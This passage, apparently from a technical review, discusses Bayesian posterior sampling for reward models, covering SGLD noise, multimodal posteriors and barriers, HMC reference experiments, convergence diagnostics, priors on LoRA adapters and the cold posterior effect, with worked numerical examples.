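A more basic doubt is whether the injected noise is large enough for this to count as sampling. With a loss averaged over 4,957 questions, plain SGLD would multiply √(2 × learning rate)·ξ by 1/√4,957, or about 0.014. Sahin and colleagues chose the factor by validation performance and used 0.000003 on OpenBookQA, which is about 4,700 times smaller. Over the whole run, the injected noise adds up to a standard deviation of roughly 0.000002 per weight, while a single AdamW step can move a weight by 0.0001.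 They also left out the prior because they saw no meaningful difference when they included one. The ten adapters are therefore best understood as an ensemble trained with an unusual gradient estimate, and their differences must come almost entirely from the randomness of separate training runs.

The robust estimate could have a further weakness on preference data. Each OpenBookQA question has one correct answer, but labellers legitimately disagree about responses, and a median gives minority labels less influence. In the one-weight example, with one comparison per gradient and the limit set as on OpenBookQA, the estimate treats a 70% majority as about 74%. The effect could be smaller or larger in a network with millions of weights, where gradients behave differently. Any test on a reward model should therefore include a calibration check on pairs where labellers disagree.

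### Sampling a head or a whole network

Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues compared applying SGLD to all the layers of an image classifier with applying it to the last layer alone. On full networks, SGLD tended to diverge unless the learning rate was very small, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fell from 70.5% to 67.7%. SGLD on the last layer was stable and maintained accuracy.

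They then measured how well each method's confidence identified wrong predictions. On the two photograph datasets where they ran both versions of SGLD, last-layer SGLD improved on the ordinary network by only 1% to 2%, and full-network SGLD was 12% to 18% worse. SGD without injected noise did about as well as last-layer SGLD, as the theory for constant step sizes suggests. The averaged probability also identified errors better than the spread of the samples did. Each figure comes from a single run.

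Mensch and colleagues ran the experiment closest to sampling a reward head. They sampled the weights of a two-layer classifier that used frozen embeddings from OPT-350M, a small language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They ran 15 chains of 10,000 steps with each method and discarded the first half of each chain. With small batches, SGLD lost accuracy, while the lattice sampler and clipped SGLD remained stable. At step sizes too large for plain SGLD, the lattice sampler was better calibrated than clipped SGLD.

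None of these classification experiments uses preference data, so their results can't establish that SGLD gives calibrated preference probabilities when applied to a reward model. Size alone doesn't rule out the method, since researchers have run it on a reward model with 9 billion weights.

For a linear head, a developer can avoid minibatch noise by computing full gradients. Once the frozen network has computed the embeddings, a full gradient over 62,000 comparisons with 2,048 features takes roughly 250 million multiplications, a small fraction of a second on a graphics processor. A preconditioner built from the Laplace curvature lets the sampler cover the range of the untested weights. The samples are then mainly useful for checking the Gaussian approximation, which is usually good for a linear head with plenty of data. An adapter needs a pass through the whole network for every comparison,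 so the developer has to use minibatches and deal with their noise.

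## When the posterior has many modes

A linear head has a posterior with one peak, or mode, so a chain that runs long enough will cover it. Two-layer heads and LoRA adapters have posteriors with many modes, and a chain that starts near one may never reach the others. How much this matters depends on whether predictions differ between modes.

### A reward model with four modes

Suppose a reward model scores a response by how far it departs from a typical answer to the same prompt. It has two inputs, x for how much longer the response is than usual and y for how much more technical. The reward is

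r(x, y) = −|ax + by|

with weights a and b. This is a neural network with two hidden units. One outputs ax + by when that is positive and zero otherwise, the other does the same for −(ax + by), and the reward is minus their sum.

Half of the training comparisons pair a typical response with one that is too long (x = 1, y = 0), and half pair a typical response with one that is too technical (x = 0, y = 1). In both halves, labellers prefer the typical response four times out of five, so the best-fitting margin is 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. This determines the sizes of a and b but not their signs, so the posterior has four modes, which are equally high under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The table omits the prior's slight pull on the weights.

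| a | b | Reward if too long and too technical | Reward if too long and too simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.39 | −2.77 | 0 |
| −1.39 | −1.39 | −2.77 | 0 |
| 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | −2.77 |
| −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | −2.77 |

Changing both signs swaps the two hidden units, so the first two rows give the same reward to every response. They are separate modes in weight space but a single mode in function space, so a sampler that finds one of them would not get any different predictions from finding the other. Larger networks have far more of these copies. The units in a layer of 128 can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, all of which give identical predictions.

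The functions in the first and third rows agree on every training comparison, but they differ on a response that is both too long and too technical. One gives a 94% probability that labellers prefer the typical response, and the other gives 50%. A sampler that visits both modes averages these to 72% and estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty at 0.13 nats. A sampler that stays in one mode gives either 94% or 50% with little epistemic uncertainty, and the training data would not reveal the problem.

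### Crossing a barrier

b has to pass through zero to get from the first row to the third. At zero, technical language has no effect on the model's predictions, and the loss on each comparison about it rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The barrier is the sum of these increases, so it grows with the amount of data.

The posterior density at the top of the barrier is lower than at the mode by a factor of e^(barrier height), so the time a Langevin chain typically takes to cross grows by roughly that factor.

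| Comparisons | Barrier height (nats) | Factor by which the wait grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 7 × 10⁴¹ |

A chain that could cover the distance in 1,000 steps without a barrier would need about 15 million steps to cross the barrier with 100 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, it would never cross in practice. Larger steps and smaller batches let the chain cross sooner, but they also distort the samples, as in the one-weight example.

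Larger networks may offer a way around the barrier. Suppose the model has a second pair of hidden units, so that the reward is −|ax + by| − |cx + dy|, and c and d start at zero. If b falls from 1.39 to 0 while d rises from 0 to 1.39, and b then falls to −1.39 while d returns to 0, the model moves from the first function to the second with the same training loss throughout. Halfway along, it computes a third function, which gives both of the new responses in the table a reward of −2.77.

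Researchers have found low-loss paths like this between separately trained image classifiers, yet ordinary training hardly ever wanders along them. An explanation comes from Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*: the valley around the path gets narrower away from its ends. Let t be the position along the path and s the distance to one side of it, and suppose the loss is

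L = ½ · g(t) · s²

The floor of the valley is flat, but a noisy chain also moves sideways. Integrating e^(−L) over the sideways coordinate s gives a density for the position t along the valley that is proportional to 1/√g(t), so the chain spends less time where the curvature g is high. The paper's formulas give 1/g(t), which overstates the effect but doesn't change its direction. The effects of many steep directions multiply, so if the curvature doubles in 100 of them, the density falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even though the loss on the valley floor is unchanged.

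Di Carlo and colleagues measured curvature along paths between Wide ResNet image classifiers and found that it rose sharply in the middle, even though the loss there was often lower than at the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where that meant a slightly higher loss. They drifted faster with small batches and large learning rates. The researchers acknowledge that their path-finding methods may favour certain kinds of path.

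The narrowing affects the posterior as well as SGD, so even a perfect sampler would spend little time in the middle of such a path. But a chain still has to cross it to reach the other end.

### The 2021 reference experiment

Until 2021, it was hard to tell how much these obstacles mattered in realistic networks, because nobody had trustworthy posterior samples to compare with. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) generated such samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), largely disregarding how much compute it took. HMC gives the weights a random velocity, follows the full-data gradient along a long trajectory, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint to correct for numerical error.

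The main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Three chains of 290 samples together used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data. The first 50 samples of each chain were discarded. A second network classified film reviews.

The researchers used R̂ to check whether the chains agreed. It compares the variance of all the pooled samples with the variance inside each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range. For predicted probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases for the photographs and 98% for the film reviews. R̂ was also low for most weights but very high for some, so the chains were in different parts of weight space while making mostly the same predictions. For a fixed amount of computation,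 two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the posterior contains connected regions that a single chain can explore and that give varied predictions. This is more encouraging than the narrow valleys that Di Carlo and colleagues found. The two findings may be compatible, because HMC samples have a higher training loss than the solutions SGD finds, and a chain may have more room to move at higher loss.

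The HMC samples then served as a reference for methods that need less compute. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method picks the same class as HMC, and total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
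|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

An ordinary ensemble was about as close to the posterior as SGLD. According to the paper's text, the ensemble had the lower total variation on ordinary images, but in its figures SGLD did. The method that came closest to the posterior repeatedly raises the step size to leave the current region, then lowers it to collect samples.

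Surprisingly, the last two columns show that HMC was less accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs than all the methods that use less compute, including a single network. The researchers' explanation is that each HMC sample is worse than an SGD solution, and that averaging makes up for this on familiar images but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with heavy noise, a single HMC sample classified about 20% correctly and an SGD solution nearly 60%. Sampling from a much colder posterior eliminated this difference.

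HMC's confidence still separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the ensemble's did. A CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a house-number image 88% of the time with HMC and 85% with the ensemble. If a reward model behaved the same way, accurate posterior samples could help flag unusual responses even as their average reward for those responses became less accurate.

Even this experiment can't prove that its chains converged. As Izmailov and colleagues point out, every chain could have missed a region that holds most of the posterior mass.

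### Chains that start from separately trained networks

Later work greatly reduced the computation needed for sampling by leaving the search for modes to ordinary training. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train several networks from different random starts, then run one chain from each trained network. Their sampler, MILE, moves the weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change their direction. The first 50,000 of each chain's 60,000 steps are for warm-up and tuning. MILE has no accept-or-reject test, so the step size has to be small enough to keep the numerical error low.

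On a bicycle-hire dataset, sampling took 5.4 minutes, compared with 48.3 minutes for a similar ensemble that used a self-tuning version of HMC. The next table shows how much of the improvement came from having several starting points and how much from sampling around each one. It gives negative log-likelihoods on held-out data, where lower is better.

| Task | Weights | Single network | Ensemble of networks | Single chain | Chains from all members |
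|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals | 850 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| Clothing images | 7,452 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.684 | 0.430 |
| Clothing images | 61,706 | 0.361 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| Film reviews | 55,778 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.583 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews | 106,190 | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

The relative benefit of sampling around one solution and of using separate starts varies a lot. On radar signals, one chain gave nearly all of the benefit. With the smaller clothing classifier, sampling around one solution helped little, and separate starts gave most of the benefit. With the smaller film-review network, neither helped much alone, but the combination did. A developer therefore can't assume that a long chain will replace an ensemble, or the reverse.

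MILE needs the gradient over the full dataset at each step, and its largest network had 106,190 weights. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to minibatches. Their first version injects no noise, so all its randomness comes from the choice of batches. They prove that, for small steps, this samples from the right distribution if and only if the batch noise is equally large in every direction.

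Real batch noise is uneven, so the improved version, pSMILE, rescales each weight by the recent standard deviation of its gradient. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, this reduced the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. On a larger network, a classifier with 428,000 weights, chains with fixed step sizes diverged, so pSMILE also adjusts the step size and cancels any step with an unusually large numerical error.

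| Network | Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | Ensemble of networks | 90.0% | 0.303 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | 0.258 |
| | pSMILE | 91.4% | 0.260 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | Ensemble of networks | 76.9% | 0.986 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | 76.4% | 0.782 |
| | pSMILE | 77.3% | 0.771 |

pSMILE clearly beat the plain ensemble in likelihood but was about level with SGLD on a cyclical schedule. Its main advantage may be that it is easier to tune. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, it improved on its starting point at every initial step size tested, over four orders of magnitude, while a momentum sampler failed badly when the step size was wrong. Some bias remains, because the rescaling treats each weight separately and the cancelled steps don't follow the rule that would make the sampling exact.

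### Why the shares can be wrong while the chain looks converged

Starting chains from trained networks finds several modes, but it doesn't determine how much weight each mode should get. If the chains never cross a barrier and are all weighted equally, a mode's weight is the proportion of training runs that ended there.

In the four-mode example, each of the two functions has half of the posterior probability. Suppose nine out of ten chains start in modes of the first function. Averaging over the chains then gives a 90% probability that labellers prefer the typical response to the one that is too long and too technical, instead of the correct 72%. With 1,000 comparisons, running the chains longer won't change this estimate.

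Some convergence guarantees don't detect this kind of error. The theorems of Sahin and colleagues concern relative Fisher information, which for samples with density q and a posterior with density p is

∫ q(θ) · ‖∇ log(q(θ)/p(θ))‖² dθ

If the samples have the right shape within each mode but are split 90:10 between the two functions, instead of 50:50 as in the posterior, the ratio q/p is 1.8 throughout one function's modes and 0.2 throughout the other's, so its slope is zero in both. The ratio changes only on the barrier, where both densities are about e⁹⁶ times lower than at the modes. The Fisher information is therefore practically zero even though 40% of the samples are in the wrong place. It would also be practically zero if every chain had stayed in one mode.

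Sahin and colleagues liken a small Fisher information to a small gradient in optimisation. A small gradient shows that a point is nearly stationary, but the point could still be a poor local minimum. Their guarantee is useful evidence that a chain has settled locally, but a developer needs other evidence about the modes the chain has never visited.

### Do reward models from one pretrained network share a region?

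None of these sampling experiments used a reward model. The most direct evidence comes from *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model and averaged their weights. If two of the models were in separate basins, a model halfway between them should rank responses badly. Instead, the accuracy of models between the two was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies, even on unfamiliar test data.

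Ramé and colleagues attribute this to shared pretraining, which limits how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Networks trained from scratch don't have this property, even when they begin with the same random weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) cites earlier work that found the same pattern in fine-tuned models generally, where models fine-tuned from one pretrained network ended up in one basin.

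This evidence has limits. To keep their models connected, Ramé and colleagues started them from a head already fitted to the frozen network, whereas reward ensembles usually start from random heads. They also measured accuracy, which ignores the scale of the rewards and so can stay high while the loss rises.

Text classifiers provide a counterexample. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed for the head and the order of the data. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the models did about equally well on ordinary test data but fell into two clusters with a barrier in the loss between them. Models in one cluster tended to rely on shared words, so they would accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat scared the dog",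 while models in the other used grammar.

Similar clusters appeared when the task was to recognise paraphrases. During training, models near the edge of a cluster sometimes moved to the other cluster, while those near the centre became more firmly settled. These clusters are the function-space modes that an uncertainty estimate needs to cover, since models from different clusters disagree mainly on unusual inputs.

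Chains or ensemble members that start from the same pretrained network probably stay in one region of the posterior, or in the few regions that randomly initialized heads let them reach. This would fit Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensemble members were too similar. Some methods deliberately keep the chain near one trained solution.

### Checking the chains by their predictions

A developer can measure the barrier between two trained reward models by evaluating the loss along the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues use this definition of its height:

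barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)], for α between 0 and 1

A large value can occur because the two models compute different functions or because their hidden units are in a different order, though reordering is less likely when both models started from the same pretrained weights. With LoRA, the developer should merge each adapter into the network first and interpolate the full matrices, because averaging A and B separately doesn't average their product. A value near zero doesn't prove that a chain could move between the models, since the low-loss region connecting them may be narrow.

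Comparing several chains is more informative, and the comparison should use their predictions. For M chains of N samples each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. The version of R̂ that Izmailov and colleagues use is

R̂ = ((M + 1)/M) · ((N − 1)/N + V/W) − (N − 1)/(MN)

Suppose that in the four-mode example, two chains of 100 samples each are in modes that represent different functions, and that margins within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.2. For comparisons like those in the training data, both chains have a mean margin of 1.39 and R̂ is about 1. For the response that is too long and too technical, the mean margins are about 2.77 and 0, and R̂ is about 145. R̂ is therefore high only if the test set includes unfamiliar responses, such as those that best-of-n selects or that a partly trained policy writes. Many software packages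 report the square root of a similar ratio, so a threshold of 1.1 is less strict in those packages than it is here.

R̂ for weights can be large even when the chains give the same rewards. For example, two chains in the first two rows of the table of modes would have a huge R̂ for a and b but identical rewards. LoRA adapters have a continuous version of this problem, because multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The factors can therefore drift far without changing the rewards. Comparing margins avoids this problem and removes any offsets between chains.

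Chains started from the same trained weights may agree only because none has left the mode where it started. A stronger test adds chains started from new random heads and, if possible, from a different pretrained network. If the mean margins of these groups differ by much more than the spread within a chain, that spread is too small to use as an error bar. Part of any difference between pretrained networks comes from what they learned before seeing any comparisons. A posterior over one network's adapter leaves that part out, but a developer deciding how far to trust a reward should include it.

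## Choosing the prior and the temperature

Even a sampler that visits every mode draws from a distribution that depends on the prior, and where the comparisons provide no evidence, it depends on the prior alone. A prior on a reward model's weights is a set of assumptions about preferences, and a developer can work out what those assumptions are before training anything.

### From weights to preferences

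With a linear head and a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the margin between two responses has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of ‖u‖²/λ, where u is the difference between their embeddings. If the margin's standard deviation is 1, about 97% of pairs have margins between −2.2 and 2.2, which correspond to preference probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. With a standard deviation of 10, only about 17% do, so a reward model drawn from that prior gives most pairs a preference probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 before it is trained on any comparisons.

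Different draws disagree about which response is better, so their average is 0.5 under either prior. The table shows what does change.

| Prior standard deviation of the margin | Pairs with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 | Pairs on which two labellers would agree | Epistemic part for an untested pair (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 73% | 70% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 17% | 92% | 0.56 |

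Developers can use the third column to choose the width. For example, if two labellers label the same few hundred pairs and agree on 70% of them, a standard deviation of about 2 is reasonable, assuming that Bradley–Terry noise accounts for all the disagreement.

A standard Gaussian prior on each weight can be much too wide. Suppose two embeddings of 2,048 numbers typically differ by 1 in each number. Their difference u then has a norm ‖u‖ of about 45, which is also the standard deviation of the margin. With weights drawn from this prior, only 4% of such pairs have a preference probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Reducing the margin's standard deviation to 2 requires a standard deviation of 0.044 per weight.

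Deeper networks have no such simple formula, but a developer can draw weights from the prior, run the network and look at the margins. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for a 20-layer image classifier from a standard Gaussian prior. Each random network put most of its probability on the same few classes regardless of the image, though the probabilities averaged over many networks were close to uniform.

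### How a bad width shows

In the one-weight example, labellers preferred the response with a worked example 70% of the time. For three prior widths, the table gives the Laplace mean and standard deviation of that weight and of a weight that no comparison tests.

| Prior standard deviation | 10 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | Untested weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 ± 0.10 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0 ± 0.1 |
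| 1 | 0.58 ± 0.55 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0 ± 1 |
| 10 | 0.84 ± 0.69 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0 ± 10 |

With the narrowest prior, ten comparisons barely reduce the standard deviation, and the estimate stays far from 0.85, the value the data alone would give. The error bar on the untested weight is also only 0.1, so the reward's error bar would barely widen on unfamiliar responses. The widest prior, by contrast, allows enormous rewards for any feature the labellers never saw.

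*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) tried the same three widths on the last layer of a fine-tuned language model. Standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 both gave lower accuracy and worse calibration than 1, and training converged more slowly as the prior widened.

If error bars don't narrow as comparisons accumulate, a developer has reason to suspect the method used to approximate the posterior as well as the prior. Variational inference, for example, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows that in wide linear networks, the best such fit can revert to the prior regardless of the data.

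### Gaussians around zero or around the pretrained weights

A Gaussian centred on zero is the easiest prior to use because it matches ordinary weight decay. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for adapters, uses weight decay to apply this prior to LoRA. The match is only approximate with AdamW, which applies the decay separately from its rescaled gradient.

This prior suits a new head, which has no earlier weights worth keeping. But a prior strength that works for one network may not work for another. *RewardUQ* searched penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 for its Bayesian linear heads, and the best values for different networks covered that whole range. With 62,000 comparisons, these penalties correspond to prior standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.013 per weight during training.

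Zero is a poor centre for a Gaussian prior on the pretrained layers. In directions that the comparisons don't constrain, a long enough chain would drift towards random weights and lose what the network had learned about language. Centring the prior on the pretrained weights avoids this, and adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. The width still matters because there are so many weights. With a billion of them, even a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight puts a typical draw at a distance of about 32 from the pretrained network. But a very narrow prior allows almost no uncertainty about the pretrained weights, so the error bars stay small even on unfamiliar text.

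A localised posterior is centred on the fine-tuned weights instead of zero. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares the two set-ups for LoRA. Chains under the zero-centred prior start from independent random draws, while chains under the localised posterior start at the fitted adapter and stay near it. The localising term isn't strictly a prior, because the preference comparisons have already determined its centre. Its strength limits how far a weight can spread when the comparisons don't constrain it. This strength also has to be chosen when sampling a reward model with 9 billion weights.

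### Priors on LoRA adapters

A zero-centred prior on an adapter is also centred on the pretrained network, because an update of zero leaves the network unchanged. However, the prior applies to the two factors, B and A, while the network's output depends only on their product. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, work out what this does. If every entry of both factors has standard deviation s and the adapter has rank r, each entry of BA has variance

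r · s⁴

With rank 16 and s = 0.1, the entries of the update have a standard deviation of 0.04. Doubling s raises that to 0.16, so a modest change in the factors' prior has a large effect on the network. At low rank r, the entries are also heavy-tailed, with most of them small and a few very large. Their kurtosis, a measure of this, is 3 + 6/r, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

LoRA code usually multiplies the update by α/r, where α is a fixed setting. The update's prior variance is then α²s⁴/r, so raising the rank from 16 to 64 cuts it to a quarter. Keeping this variance constant when the rank quadruples requires halving the prior precision of the factors.

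Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this rule on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, and found that the best precision fell faster than the rule predicts, roughly in proportion to 1/r. This happened because their Laplace approximation treats the network as linear around the fitted adapter, which changes how the prior width affects the predictions. The rule may hold better for a sampler that moves B and A freely, but this experiment didn't test one.

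For a given update BA, the smallest possible penalty on the factors is proportional to the update's nuclear norm, so weight decay on an adapter favours small updates with few non-zero singular values. The product also means that changing A has no effect on the output when B is zero. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) centres its Laplace approximation on an adapter whose product is zero, and notes that the prior alone then determines the uncertainty in A. If the same approach is used with a reward model, the data reduce only the uncertainty in B.

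### Random functions and priors on rewards

An ensemble can represent a prior without a sampler, either by adding a fixed random function to each member or by penalizing each member for moving away from its random initial weights. The two methods are equivalent for linear heads if the first also penalizes what each head learns on top of its random function.

The random functions supply only part of the posterior's spread. In the one-weight example with ten comparisons, if each member's anchor is drawn from the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1, the trained weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.30, against 0.55 for the posterior. Also resampling each member's comparisons with Poisson weights raises this to 0.54. With 1,000 comparisons, anchoring alone gives 0.005, against the posterior's 0.07. An ensemble therefore needs resampling to capture uncertainty about familiar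 pairs, and random functions to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar ones.

The size of the random starting weights should also match the strength of the penalty. For a two-layer head on an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the strongest anchoring penalty in the *RewardUQ* search corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 1.5 per weight, but the first layer's starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Weights that the training comparisons don't constrain keep the spread of their starting values, however strong the penalty is. If disagreement on unfamiliar responses is too small, the developer should first try larger starting weights.

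It may seem more natural to state the prior over rewards directly. For instance, one could assume that rewards for unrelated responses to a prompt differ by about 2, that rewards for paraphrases are almost equal, and that rewards in unfamiliar languages are as uncertain as they would be with no data. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues describe two established approaches, specifying the distribution over functions directly or choosing the weight prior so that the resulting functions match a target.

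A linear head already has a prior of this kind, because the prior covariance of two rewards is the dot product of their embeddings divided by λ. A developer who specifies the reward prior separately can treat responses as distinct even when their embeddings are nearly identical, and can leave out the arbitrary constant for each prompt by specifying only margins. But the developer must choose which responses to impose the prior on, and the network may behave differently on others.

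### What temperature does

The temperature T controls how concentrated the posterior is. The tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the negative log-posterior. In SGLD, the injected noise becomes √(2hT)·ξ, where h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. A temperature of 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, while a temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every comparison ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

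Some methods temper the likelihood but not the prior. This difference matters for a reward model, as the example with ten comparisons shows.

| Version | Tested weight | Untested weight |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.58 ± 0.55 | 0 ± 1 |
| T = 0.1, whole posterior | 0.58 ± 0.17 | 0 ± 0.32 |
| T = 0.1, likelihood only | 0.81 ± 0.21 | 0 ± 1 |

Cooling the whole posterior, rather than only the likelihood, makes the model more certain about things it has no data on. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that with Gaussian priors, both methods can reach the same set of posteriors if one also searches over the prior width. In practice people often change the temperature but leave the width fixed, so the two methods give different error bars.

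Weight decay can hide the same problem. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives the prior variance in a Langevin sampler as T/γ, where γ is the weight decay, so lowering the temperature T without lowering γ narrows the prior.

### The cold posterior effect

T = 1 should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood were right, but Wenzel and colleagues' image classifier did worse at T = 1 than a single network trained with SGD. Its accuracy and likelihood improved markedly below T = 0.1, and it still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. Their film-review classifier did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers with good results had used cold posteriors (T < 1), at least two of them by accident.

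They first checked whether inaccurate sampling caused the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with HMC and T = 1 was best. The effect remained on the real tasks when they changed the batch size, and on the image classifier when they changed the variance of the Gaussian prior. In a separate test, it grew with network size.

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, partly explains the effect. When Izmailov and colleagues turned it off, the effect disappeared from the image classifier. But the film-review classifier showed the effect without augmentation, so there must be other causes.

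Preference data are rarely augmented in this way, but something similar happens when a developer expands a ranking of four responses into six comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, so treating them as independent overcounts the evidence, which is a reason to use a temperature above 1.

Another explanation for the cold posterior effect, from Aitchison, is that dataset builders discard examples on which labellers disagree. If an example is kept only when S labellers agree, its label stands for S labels, and the best temperature should be about 1/S. Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect by curating data artificially, but found no such effect in a real curated dataset.

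Filtering has a clear effect on Bradley–Terry models. Suppose each labeller prefers A with probability p and the developer keeps only pairs on which three labellers agree. Among the kept labels, A wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³) = σ(3m)

where m is the original margin. A preference of 70% becomes 93%. A reward model trained on these pairs learns margins three times too large for predicting one labeller's choice. Dividing the margins by three fixes this, while cooling the posterior would make it worse.

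A third possible cause of the cold posterior effect is a poor prior. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. Fully connected networks had heavy-tailed weights, and neighbouring weights in image filters were correlated. Heavy-tailed priors improved the fully connected networks and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. Correlated priors improved a larger image classifier but slightly strengthened the effect.

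Heavy-tailed priors that improved predictions didn't always improve uncertainty estimates. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy tails made calibration worse on handwritten digits and left the detection of unfamiliar images about the same. On clothing images, calibration improved but detection got worse. Better accuracy alone is therefore not enough reason to adopt a heavy-tailed prior for a reward head.

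Noci and colleagues showed that data augmentation, data curation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, so they expect no simple fix. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that priors learned from data seem to weaken the effect in small models but strengthen it in larger ones. Learning the prior of a large reward model may therefore make the effect worse.

Recent work on language models treats temperature mostly as a setting to tune. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which runs SGLD on language models, includes a separate temperature because the effective amount of training data may differ from the number of examples. In reinforcement learning, *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors improved performance in small video games, though agents there rely on their uncertainty to explore. These results don't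 determine the right temperature for a reward model. T = 1 is the sensible default, and if a much lower temperature works best, that is a sign that something else is wrong.

### Setting both on held-out comparisons

A developer can set the two in this order:

1. Hold out three sets of comparisons with separate prompts: one like the training data, one deliberately unlike it (another language, or responses from a newer policy), and one for the final test.
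2. Draw weights from each candidate prior, compute the margins on a few hundred pairs, and discard widths that imply implausible agreement between labellers.
3. At T = 1, compute the posterior for each remaining width and measure the negative log-likelihood on the first two sets.
4. Discard widths that do clearly worse on familiar pairs. Among the rest, choose the one that does best on unfamiliar pairs, and check that its spread there is larger where its errors are larger.
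5. Try likelihood temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 3. Keep 1 unless another value wins on both sets by more than chance would explain.
6. Divide all the sampled margins by one number, fitted on the first set, and evaluate the result once on the final test set.

The last step is ordinary temperature scaling, which is separate from the posterior temperature. On a small version of WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution task, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) found that temperature scaling reduced calibration error less than the paper's own Bayesian adapter did. Temperature scaling also needs enough data, as Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that it made both likelihood and calibration worse with only 13 validation examples.

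The second held-out set matters because familiar comparisons contain little information about the prior or the temperature. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, prior standard deviations of 1 and 10 give almost the same weight and error bar. Averaging over the posterior changes the predicted probability by only 0.0002, so no realistic test set could distinguish T = 1 from T = 0. But the error bar on the untested weight differs by a factor of ten between the two priors, and it vanishes at T = 0 if the temperature applies to the whole posterior.

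Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, show that the choice of temperature can be erratic. They simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 examples and chose the likelihood's temperature by squared error on a held-out 30%. About half the time, this method chose a temperature of effectively zero, and the other temperatures it chose rose as the data grew. Leave-one-out cross-validation was steadier in the simulations, but on census wage data it also sometimes chose the extreme value.

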